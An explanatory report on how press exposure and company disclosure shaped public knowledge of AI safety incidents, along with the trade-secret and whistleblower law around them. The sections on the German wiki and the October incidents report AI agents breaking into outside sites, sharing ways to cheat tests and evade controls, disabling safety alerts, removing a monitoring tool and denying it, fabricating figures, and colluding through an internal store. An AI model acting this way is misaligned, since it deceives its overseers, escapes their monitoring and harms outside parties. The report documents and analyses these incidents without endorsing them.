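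Michigan used a flawed automated system that wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. Someone who read about it might distrust a benefits system in another state, even if a different company had built it. Longoni and colleagues point out that agencies buy or build their systems separately, so the systems are unlikely to be much alike. Generalising from one chatbot to another makes more sense when both run on the same underlying model, because they may share its faults. Journalists would help readers decide how far to generalise by naming the model and the other products that use it.

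These experiments compared algorithms with people. The results give some reason to expect that readers who learn that one AI developer misled them will also lose trust in its rivals, but the experiments did not test this.

### Does constant exposure make people cynical?

If one scandal can damage trust in honest companies, repeated scandals might persuade people that every company lies. Exposure would then leave the public worse informed, because someone who distrusts every company is as bad at telling which ones are honest as someone who trusts them all.

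More exposure need not have this effect if the reporting is accurate. Suppose the reporters in the earlier example improved so much that the chance of a damaging report about a company that was not candid rose from 0.30 to 0.90. The number of companies with a damaging report would rise from 76 to 196. But of the 804 companies without one, 784 would be candid, so the reader could be almost 98% sure that any one of them was candid, up from 85%. She would see more than twice as many companies exposed, but she would have better reason to trust the rest.

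Careless reporting has a different result. If it raised the chance of a damaging report about a candid company from 0.02 to 0.15, while the chance for other companies stayed at 0.30, 120 of the 180 reports would concern candid companies. A reader who knew this should still think an accused company is 67% likely to be candid. A reader who didn't know it, and kept treating each report as reliable, would wrongly lose trust in those 120 companies.

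Readers may notice that scandals have become more common without noticing which companies have avoided them, and evidence from household shareholding suggests that some do react this way. Published figures can also mislead readers. Lyft's published total of sexual assault and misconduct reports is far higher than Uber's, mainly because Lyft includes more kinds of incident, so a reader who compared only the totals would think worse of Lyft even though it disclosed more.

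On the other hand, distrust of a company may not last long. In 2018, news reports revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* found small effects on affected users' trust and on their intention to keep using Facebook, and the differences between the groups in the study disappeared within six months. The last survey had only 183 participants, so it could have missed a small lasting effect. Comparing groups of users also can't show how much the news coverage lowered everybody's trust.

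A quick recovery in trust does not necessarily mean that the company has become more trustworthy. In a follow-up experiment with 653 people, the researchers found that victims came to view the platform more favourably when leaving it would have been difficult. They attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, which people can relieve by deciding that the platform isn't so bad.

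Lasting cynicism would also weaken deterrence. People who assume every company hides its problems may still care about a battery that catches fire, but they won't be surprised to learn that the maker kept quiet about it. C would then shrink, and reporters would have to expose a larger share of hidden problems to persuade the same company to disclose.

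## What has independent reporting revealed and changed at frontier AI developers?

Reporters have revealed several safety problems that frontier AI developers knew about but had not disclosed. In the clearest case, Reuters reported on 4 September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over part of a German website. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and, less than two weeks later, published rules for reporting others.

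### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, but hardly anyone had for years. In May 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing began posting there without authorisation, largely to share ways to cheat in tests and avoid the company's controls. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they used the site for about two months.

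Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They and two colleagues, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, used the wiki's edit history to rebuild pages that a moderator had deleted. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives a total of roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Accounts of the Reuters story give "more than 15,000" edits.

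The researchers then had to show whose agents these were. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, about half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI, and public server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also pointed to visits by OpenAI employees afterward. Each clue is weak by itself, since anyone can choose a username with OpenAI in it, Azure has many customers, and employees might visit a strange website because a friend sent them a link. Together they made a good circumstantial case, and OpenAI's confirmation settled the matter. Transluce had no such confirmation for the traces it found on the Canadian archive's website.

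Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* explains that the researchers worked only from what the agents had written on the wiki. The researchers noted that the agents' private reasoning would reveal much more about why they acted as they did, but only OpenAI would hold those records.

The posts also could not show what OpenAI's staff knew. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had learned of the episode weeks before publication, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, a Russian-language account of the story. Four others described resistance to a wider internal inquiry, including from legal advisers. Without these sources, the public would have learned that the agents had misbehaved, but not that OpenAI had apparently known and kept quiet.

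### OpenAI's response

OpenAI denied to Reuters that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the sources are anonymous and the company's internal messages are private. But the denial covers only the lawyers and the investigation, while Reuters also reported that executives had decided not to publish. Nolan goes further in an account of the story, writing that executives had pressed employees to keep quiet.

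OpenAI also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it see the report before publication, which it said kept it from responding meaningfully. A company should have enough detail and time to correct mistakes, and OpenAI's logs might have shown that some of the posts came from somebody else. But Reuters could have given OpenAI the name of the site, the dates and the main allegations without sharing the full report. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* points out that sharing a full report in advance would not be normal journalistic practice.

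OpenAI evidently knew enough to dispute some of the findings. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed, based on its own analysis. It also said the activity was unrelated to the attack that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI may have done this analysis only after Reuters called, but it was able to do it.

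On 5 September, OpenAI posted a statement on X acknowledging what it called the "wiki incident". LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* quotes the company as saying that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (an AI system acting against the intentions of its developer or user). The statement did not say when OpenAI learned of the posts. Gizmodo asked whether the company had known before Reuters contacted it, but had received no answer by the time it published.

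According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. This explanation is better evidence of earlier knowledge than anything in the statement of 5 September, because OpenAI could only have had reasons for not disclosing the activity if it knew about it.

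### Was OpenAI's silence misleading?

OpenAI's explanation has some merit. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, described new kinds of failure during internal use of a model built for long tasks. On 26 August, the company had also published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own investigation the same day. Readers of these documents would have known that OpenAI's agents did not always follow instructions.

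But such a reader could easily have believed that OpenAI knew of only one outside site that its agents had misused, Hugging Face. If staff learned about DseWiki "weeks" before 4 September, they probably knew by the time the Hugging Face report came out. OpenAI may be right that the wiki did not belong in that report, but it could have announced the incident separately.

The explanation also depends on whether the agents had tried to hack the wiki, which is disputed. If Olejnik is right, it was a security incident after all. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying both that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared" and that misalignment was having "new types of real-world impact". An incident can resemble earlier ones and still affect somebody new, but the effect on that person's website is a reason to publish it.

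After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said that it had refused to answer. It is unclear whether the company knew about the wiki when it replied. The refusal left the lawmakers unable to tell whether OpenAI had nothing to report or was withholding something, though it was not a false statement. The European Commission, which can require incident reports under EU law, confirmed on 7 September that it had received one about the wiki, but would not say when.

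OpenAI's omission was probably misleading, though less serious than Cruise's. OpenAI let people assume that a list of incidents was complete, while Cruise repeated a sentence to reporters after its staff knew what the sentence left out.

### The new reporting rules

OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes the company's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc". OpenAI had often waited until it had several cases to report together, or had added them to the system card for its next model. It now intends to publish cases sooner, even when it has not explained or fixed the behaviour.

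Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then sort into one of three groups. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims for six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for minor investigations, but that these targets are not binding and larger investigations have no fixed timetable. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI may publish a notice before it finishes investigating, but that legal and security obligations can delay the details.

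The cases that matter most to outsiders are in the group without a timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have required a larger investigation, Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. The wiki, like Hugging Face, belonged to someone else, so that incident would probably have fallen into the same group. If so, the new rules would not have obliged OpenAI to publish it by any particular date.

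Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. That might help if a cautious middle manager overruled them, but it would help less in a case like DseWiki, where Reuters reported that the executives themselves had chosen not to make it public.

*“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six incidents with the framework, all involving unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model made up earnings figures it could not find and presented them as real. In another, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged answers through an internal software store. OpenAI said the reports were not a full list and did not show how often such behaviour occurs.

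Outsiders can measure OpenAI's delays because the reports include the dates it discovered the incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists discoveries on 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so OpenAI published 114, 69 and 38 days later. Even the shortest delay, about 27 business days, was more than twice the new 12-day target.

One of the uploads to a public website took place in October 2025, but OpenAI seems to have found it only the following May. During those seven months, even a reporter with excellent sources inside the company would not have learned about the upload from them, because they did not know about it either.

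### Did OpenAI meet its targets in October?

On 20 October, OpenAI reported two more incidents, both during internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent switched off safety alerts to the security team. On 6 October, another removed a monitoring tool and then told the user it hadn't, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

Whether OpenAI met its targets depends on when the timing starts, which news accounts of the framework do not make clear. It could start when the incident happens, when somebody discovers it, when an employee flags it or when staff assign it to a group. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) says that OpenAI discovered the second incident on 6 October, but for the first it gives only the date it happened. The lower figures below exclude 12 October, a public holiday in the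 United States.

| If the clock started on | Business days to publication | Six-day target | 12-day target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October, the date of the first incident | 11 or 12 | Missed | Met |
| 6 October, the date of the second incident | 9 or 10 | Missed | Met |
| 9 to 11 October | 6 or 7 | Met only if 12 October is left out | Met |
| 12 October or later | 6 or fewer | Met | Met |

OpenAI therefore met the 12-day target on any reading. It met the six-day target only if it started counting at least three days after the later incident, or six days if 12 October counts as a business day. The six-day target may not have applied, since OpenAI might have decided that both cases needed a minor investigation. The slowest group seems less likely, because it is mainly for incidents involving outsiders, and Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*,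 found that OpenAI had listed no affected outside parties.

The Pulse of NH also describes the report as "updated" on 20 October. If an earlier version contained either incident, OpenAI was faster than the table suggests.

The delays of 14 and 17 days are much shorter than the 38 to 114 days for the September incidents. That is an improvement if the two October incidents are typical. But OpenAI selects the cases it publishes, and a company can easily meet a deadline for an incident that is simple to explain. NDTV reported that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. Outsiders would also need the discovery dates of those cases and of any the company decided not to publish.

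### Why did OpenAI change its rules?

The timing suggests that the Reuters story prompted the new framework. OpenAI promised the framework the day after the story appeared, in the same statement that acknowledged the wiki incident. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) also says that the report on the wiki prompted the company to admit that its incident reporting had to improve. No connection this close is known between the Forbes article and Cruise's correction.

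OpenAI was already under pressure and might have written similar rules later in the year anyway. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes criticism of OpenAI's slow disclosures after the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers were asking questions, and the company said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world. It had also published some failures without any known prompting from a reporter, including those in its post of 20 July.

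The effects of the researchers' work and Reuters' reporting are harder to separate, because the researchers gave their findings exclusively to the news agency and both published on the same day. If the researchers had only put their report on a website, OpenAI would still have had to explain thousands of posts, many of them under its own name. But it could have said that it was grateful to learn of the problem and would investigate, an answer that outsiders would have had little reason to doubt without Reuters' sources.

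The story about an obscure wiki probably had so much effect because of the pressure that followed the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI acted that weekend because of the story itself. If the same posts had surfaced a year earlier, the company might have treated them as a curiosity. This also limits what we can learn from the case about other developers, since few exposures will come six weeks after a public emergency.

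The story changed what OpenAI discloses, but OpenAI still decides which incidents to publish and how to group them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

An earlier case had a quicker and more definite result. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars.

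Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions and Altman's signature. The signature made his explanation less convincing, though it doesn't prove that he had read the relevant clause. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

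Other causes are less plausible here than in the wiki case, because the agreements had existed for years and the company reversed them within days of the first article. The documents also left little to argue about, because the dispute was over the wording of contracts rather than the behaviour of a computer system.

The agreements affected the people best able to check the company's safety disclosures. A former safety researcher who faced losing most of her savings had a strong reason not to contradict her old employer. Removing that threat may have made later reporting easier, though nobody can count how many conversations took place because of it.

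### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about violence. Staff had discussed whether to tell the police, and the company had decided not to.

OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account and said the activity had not met its standard for contacting the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. After the attack, the company gave the police information about the account. The newspaper therefore told the public what the authorities already knew.

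OpenAI had good reasons not to publish a user's conversations in June 2025. Most people who write about violence do not commit any, and a company that reported all of them would harm many innocent users. But few users could have known how OpenAI decided when to call the police, so most couldn't object that the standard was too high or too low.

After the story, Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and OpenAI agreed to change its criteria for referring accounts to the police. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. Even without the story, the facts might have come out through the police, because the attack would have led to questions about the attacker's internet use. The Journal's story forced OpenAI to answer within weeks, while the families and the government were paying attention. The story's effect on safety is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether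 a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack.

### Gemini's break-ins

The Wall Street Journal's September story about Gemini led Google to confirm three break-ins from May that it had not made public. Google blamed the way its testing partner had set up the test.

That explanation might reduce the blame on Gemini, but it doesn't account for the four months of silence. Other developers would still want to know about a misconfigured test. Anthropic's break-ins, which it did not discover until July, had also happened during misconfigured tests. A warning from Google in June might have led Anthropic to look a month earlier.

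OpenAI responded to the wiki story with a promise to publish future incidents, but Google's confirmation included no widely reported promise of that kind. The reporting corrected what the public knew about one event. Showing that it also changed Google's policy would require evidence that the company later disclosed a similar incident before a reporter asked about it.

### Who told the public first?

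The table lists notable incidents that became public in 2026, ordered by event date where known. A dash means the date is uncertain.

| Incident | Event | Company knew | Public knew | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account | June 2025 | June 2025 | February | Press |
| OpenAI: six training and testing incidents | From October 2025 | 25 May to 9 August, where dated | 16 September | Company |
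| Anthropic: break-ins at three organisations | From April | Late July | 30 July | Company |
| Google: Gemini's break-ins at three companies | May | – | September | Press |
| OpenAI: DseWiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers and press |
| OpenAI: failures of a long-running model | Before 20 July | Before 20 July | 20 July | Company |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Victim; OpenAI later named its own agents |
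| OpenAI: US government websites | Summer | – | September | Company |
| OpenAI: weakened monitoring | 3 and 6 October | By 6 October for the second | 20 October | Company |
| OpenAI: RubyGems, a store of software packages | – | – | By mid-September | Third party |
| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | – | – | About 9 September | Company |
| Meta: misalignment incident | – | – | By mid-September | Company |
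| Moonshot AI: misalignment incident | – | – | By mid-September | Company |

The Standard reported that OpenAI acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after a third party made it public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, the company itself reported the incidents at government websites. The Indian Express says Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened.

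Companies were the first to reveal eight of the 13 incidents in the table, and outsiders were the first to reveal the other five. These figures can't be used to estimate the share of incidents that companies disclose, because the table, like the studies of corporate fraud, includes only what has come to light.

Researchers could, in principle, estimate the total number of incidents, including those not disclosed. Suppose developers have disclosed 20 incidents, and outside researchers who search without looking at that list find ten. If eight of the ten are on the list, developers are probably disclosing about four in five, and the total is about 25. If only two are on it, the share disclosed is probably about one in five, and the total is about 100. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

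This method doesn't work on the table. Reporters look for incidents that companies have not disclosed, because disclosed incidents are no longer news, so their findings will always have little overlap with company disclosures. To use the method, researchers would have to record every incident they found, including those already public. Even then, they could estimate only the number of incidents that leave traces outside the company.

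The table shows that last limit. All five incidents that outsiders revealed involved somebody beyond the developer, such as the owner of a website or the police. The purely internal ones, including the October incidents and the six in September, became public because OpenAI published them. Perhaps only a few employees know when an agent switches off an alert inside OpenAI, but the victim of a break-in can find evidence of it, and each company, contractor or official who learns of it is another possible source for a reporter.

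If employees talk, reporters can still learn about events inside a developer that no outside victim could reveal. Late in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

The dates also show the difference between slow detection and slow disclosure. Anthropic took about three months to find its first break-ins, then disclosed them within days. Google's Gemini case became public about four months after the event, and Google had known about it for at least part of that time. More press scrutiny could have shortened Google's delay by giving the company a reason to publish before someone else did. It would have done little to shorten Anthropic's delay unless it had also persuaded the company to search its records sooner.

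All the companies' own disclosures in the table date from 20 July or later, after Hugging Face revealed that someone had broken into its systems. Developers had published worrying test results before then, often in system cards. The later cluster may show that one exposure can make other companies look for problems and report them. A simpler explanation is that the models had become capable enough that summer to cause more incidents.

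## How does commercial secrecy limit reporting on AI developers?

AI developers have good reasons to keep some information secret, but the contracts and policies that protect it also cover facts about safety. That makes those facts harder to find and riskier for employees to reveal, though reporters still obtain many of them.

### What developers have good reason to withhold

Spies and thieves target AI companies. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Reuters described both cases in a November 2026 report on OpenAI's security, which NDTV published as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

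| Information | Reason to withhold it | What the developer can usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves | Anyone with a copy could run the model without its safeguards | How the model behaved in tests |
| Model designs | Rivals could copy them | Whether a design makes the model harder to monitor |
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Attackers could use them | The details, once engineers have fixed the flaw |
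| Hazardous biological detail | It could help someone make a weapon | Which test the model took and how it scored |
| Users' data | Privacy | Policies and totals |

Developers have a weaker case for keeping test results, incidents and broken commitments secret, because a rival can't build a better model by learning that an agent broke into a website or that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run.

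A good reason for secrecy can also stop applying. In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology. Executives told the whole company and the board that April, but they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI was right to keep quiet about the weakness until it had fixed it. After that, it could have announced the breach without revealing what the hacker took.

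Sometimes a model's design is a safety issue. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to find out why a model misbehaved. On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but he too was concerned about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

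The public mainly needs to know whether a new technique makes dangerous behaviour harder to catch. A developer could answer this by publishing how often its monitors detect misbehaviour in the old and new models, without revealing the design details that rivals would like to know.

### How companies enforce secrecy

Employees usually sign confidentiality agreements, which can cover almost anything the company has not published. Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, which Vox exposed in 2024, departing employees could also lose their shares if they criticised the company.

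OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026, version of 12 January) encourages staff to report safety concerns internally. It also says they are always free to go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI, and promises to protect them from retaliation if they do so in good faith. But its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", and unauthorised use of alternative communication channels. OpenAI expects staff to report conduct that might break company policy.

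Under these rules, an employee has a right to send California's attorney general a memo about a dangerous model. Sending the same memo to a newspaper may be misconduct, and OpenAI expects any colleague who finds out to report it. The company has some reason to treat the two differently, because an official can keep the memo's technical details confidential. But an official can also ignore the memo without the public finding out.

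### The three dismissed researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had begun a leak investigation within weeks of The Information's story about Astra. A week before the firings, security staff called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the messaging app Signal.

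OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, not to a reporter. Greenblatt denies being the source of any confidential information in The Information's story. The three say they never shared OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company.

| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on handling sensitive information | They never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled |
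| Safety concerns | Played no part | Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests |
| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice |
| Contact with Greenblatt | Suspected leak | Korbak's job included working with METR, which had hired Greenblatt, and Balesni had permission to speak to him |
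| Wang's access to an executive's email | Not a problem in itself | The company gave it as the reason for her dismissal, though she had asked to lose the access and reported opening a message by mistake |

OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been arguing that developers should agree to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt.

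OpenAI answered the researchers' open letter on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. If OpenAI has proof that the three gave away a model's design, most companies would have done the same. But Korbak says the reason he was given was that he had dealt with a third party through unapproved channels, which concerns how he communicated, not what he revealed. OpenAI's policy lets it treat that as misconduct without proving a leak. The disappearing messages don't support either side, because they could have hidden a leak or protected an innocent conversation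 from hackers.

The dismissals may discourage potential sources even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers. Employees can see that one news story led investigators to ask for colleagues' phones, and that they might lose their jobs over contact with someone who isn't a journalist. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties, but he has an interest in the dispute, and nobody has surveyed the staff.

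OpenAI had fired researchers over alleged leaks before, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Insiders told The Information about those dismissals, so the firings had not stopped leaks altogether.

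### Which disclosures does the law protect?

American law protects employees who take secrets to the authorities far better than those who take them to reporters.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. Information qualifies as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the act, individuals are immune from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal, but not disclosures to journalists.

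California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law itself. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but the law does not list journalists among the permitted recipients.

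Suppose an engineer who runs dangerous-capability tests finds that her employer, a large Californian developer, skipped one that its safety framework requires. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so this is a suspected violation, and both laws protect her if she sends her evidence to the attorney general. If the office takes no action and she then gives the same evidence to a newspaper, neither law protects that disclosure. If a colleague in sales had found the evidence instead, SB 53's special protection would not cover even his report to the attorney general, though other laws might help him.

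Article 5 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to reject a trade-secret claim if the disclosure was an exercise of freedom of expression, including freedom of the media, or if someone revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The article can therefore protect both a reporter and her source, even if the misconduct was legal. But it is a defence only against trade-secret claims, so an employee who reveals misconduct could still lose her job.

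A separate EU directive on whistleblowers covers retaliation. As OpenAI's policy explains in its appendix for Europe, the law may protect someone who goes to the media in any of three situations:

- she has already reported the problem, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest;
- she reasonably believes that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation, or that someone may conceal or destroy the evidence.

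The strongest protection is in Europe, but many of the people with the most important information work in California and would usually have to rely on American law.

### Can a company make reporters name their sources?

In 2004, two websites for Apple enthusiasts, PowerPage and AppleInsider, published details of an unannounced Apple audio product. Apple sued the unknown leakers and tried to obtain their names from the publishers and PowerPage's email provider.

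In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court stopped Apple from forcing the disclosure of who had leaked information to websites. It held that the state's protections for reporters' sources applied to the websites, and that federal law barred their email provider from handing over messages. Apple argued that it needed the names to protect a trade secret, but the court found that a trade secret claim did not automatically outweigh the journalists' right to protect their sources. It also noted that Apple had not tried every other way to find the leaker, such as questioning its own employees under oath.

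The ruling helps anyone reporting on AI developers in California, but it doesn't protect a source whom the company finds some other way. A developer that cannot question a reporter can still search its own email, check who opened a document, and ask to see employees' phones. The ruling may encourage companies to investigate their staff more thoroughly.

It is unclear whether a company can win damages from a newspaper for publishing a trade secret. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio station that had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern. The station had played no part in the recording. The court expressly left open whether this protection extends to trade secrets. A reporter who only receives a document is therefore in a stronger position than one who asks an employee to take it, but neither can be certain of winning.

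### CBS and the tobacco interview

A news organisation may hold back a true story because it fears a lawsuit. In 1995, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. Wigand said the company's leaders knew nicotine was addictive, although its chief executive had told Congress he believed it was not.

Wigand had signed a confidentiality agreement, and CBS's lawyers warned that Brown & Williamson might sue the network for inducing him to break it, a claim known as tortious interference. Truth is a defence against libel, but it might not have protected CBS from this claim, because Wigand would have broken the agreement even if everything he said was true. In November 1995, CBS broadcast a version of the programme without the interview. Westinghouse was about to buy the network, and critics suspected that executives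 feared a huge lawsuit would disrupt the sale.

Wigand also testified in a lawsuit that Mississippi brought against tobacco companies. The Wall Street Journal published his testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview the following month. The confidentiality agreement delayed the story by about three months but did not stop it, partly because the lawsuit gave Wigand another way to speak.

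AI developers can afford lawsuits at least as easily as a tobacco company could, and a small newsletter is less able to defend against one than CBS was. But a developer that sues over a safety story also draws attention to it and may have to hand over internal documents. The CBS case shows that an agreement can suppress a story for a while without a judge ruling on it. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because outlets rarely announce the stories they have dropped.

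### Is all the evidence inside the company?

In its extreme form, the argument that secrecy makes reporting impossible has three premises, each partly true: all the evidence is inside the company, insiders will not talk, and outsiders could not interpret the evidence if they had it.

AI agents can leave evidence on other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did on DseWiki. A developer can't delete a website owner's logs, and agents will probably leave more of this evidence as they do more work on the open internet.

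Outsiders can also examine the product without a source inside the company. In 2024, a data engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, found that ChatGPT's app for Mac computers stored conversations as plain text, which anyone with access to the computer could read. After The Verge contacted OpenAI about the flaw, the company released an update that encrypted the conversations.

Journalists can also use developers' published promises. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared versions of Anthropic's safety framework. In 2023, the company had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication,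 it added that its current framework did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also included detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching the level. Readers could check the dispute because the relevant documents were public.

Commercial secrecy limits reporting much more for events that leave no trace outside the company, such as an unpublished test or a decision not to run one. Reporters can learn about these only from the company, an official, or someone with inside knowledge.

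### Do insiders talk?

Reuters based its November report on five people familiar with OpenAI's security practices. They said staff had warned senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information relatively easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could also see technical details of many unrelated projects. Three of the people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated computer environments) where researchers test new models.

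OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store did not contain its model weights. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. These answers are compatible with what the five people said. The word "now" suggests that some of their complaints may once have been right, though the answers also suggest that some may be out of date.

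The five may have heard about some of the problems from each other, but outsiders had independently shown that OpenAI's defences were imperfect. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers had broken into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July and reached internal systems, including the shared code. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

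After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced a new "security sprint". According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, the company would work with the security start-up Cathedral Systems and more than quadruple its rewards to outsiders who find critical flaws. OpenAI had probably planned some of this earlier, because a partnership takes time to arrange, and the company had already moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. Reuters may therefore have affected the timing of the announcement more than its contents.

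Reuters published the story about a month after the three dismissals, so the firings had not stopped everyone from talking. But some of the sources may have left OpenAI or spoken to Reuters before October, and nobody knows how many other people refused to talk.

A secret is also more likely to get out when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows about an incident independently has a 1% chance of telling a reporter within a year. A crackdown on leaks might halve that chance to 0.5%.

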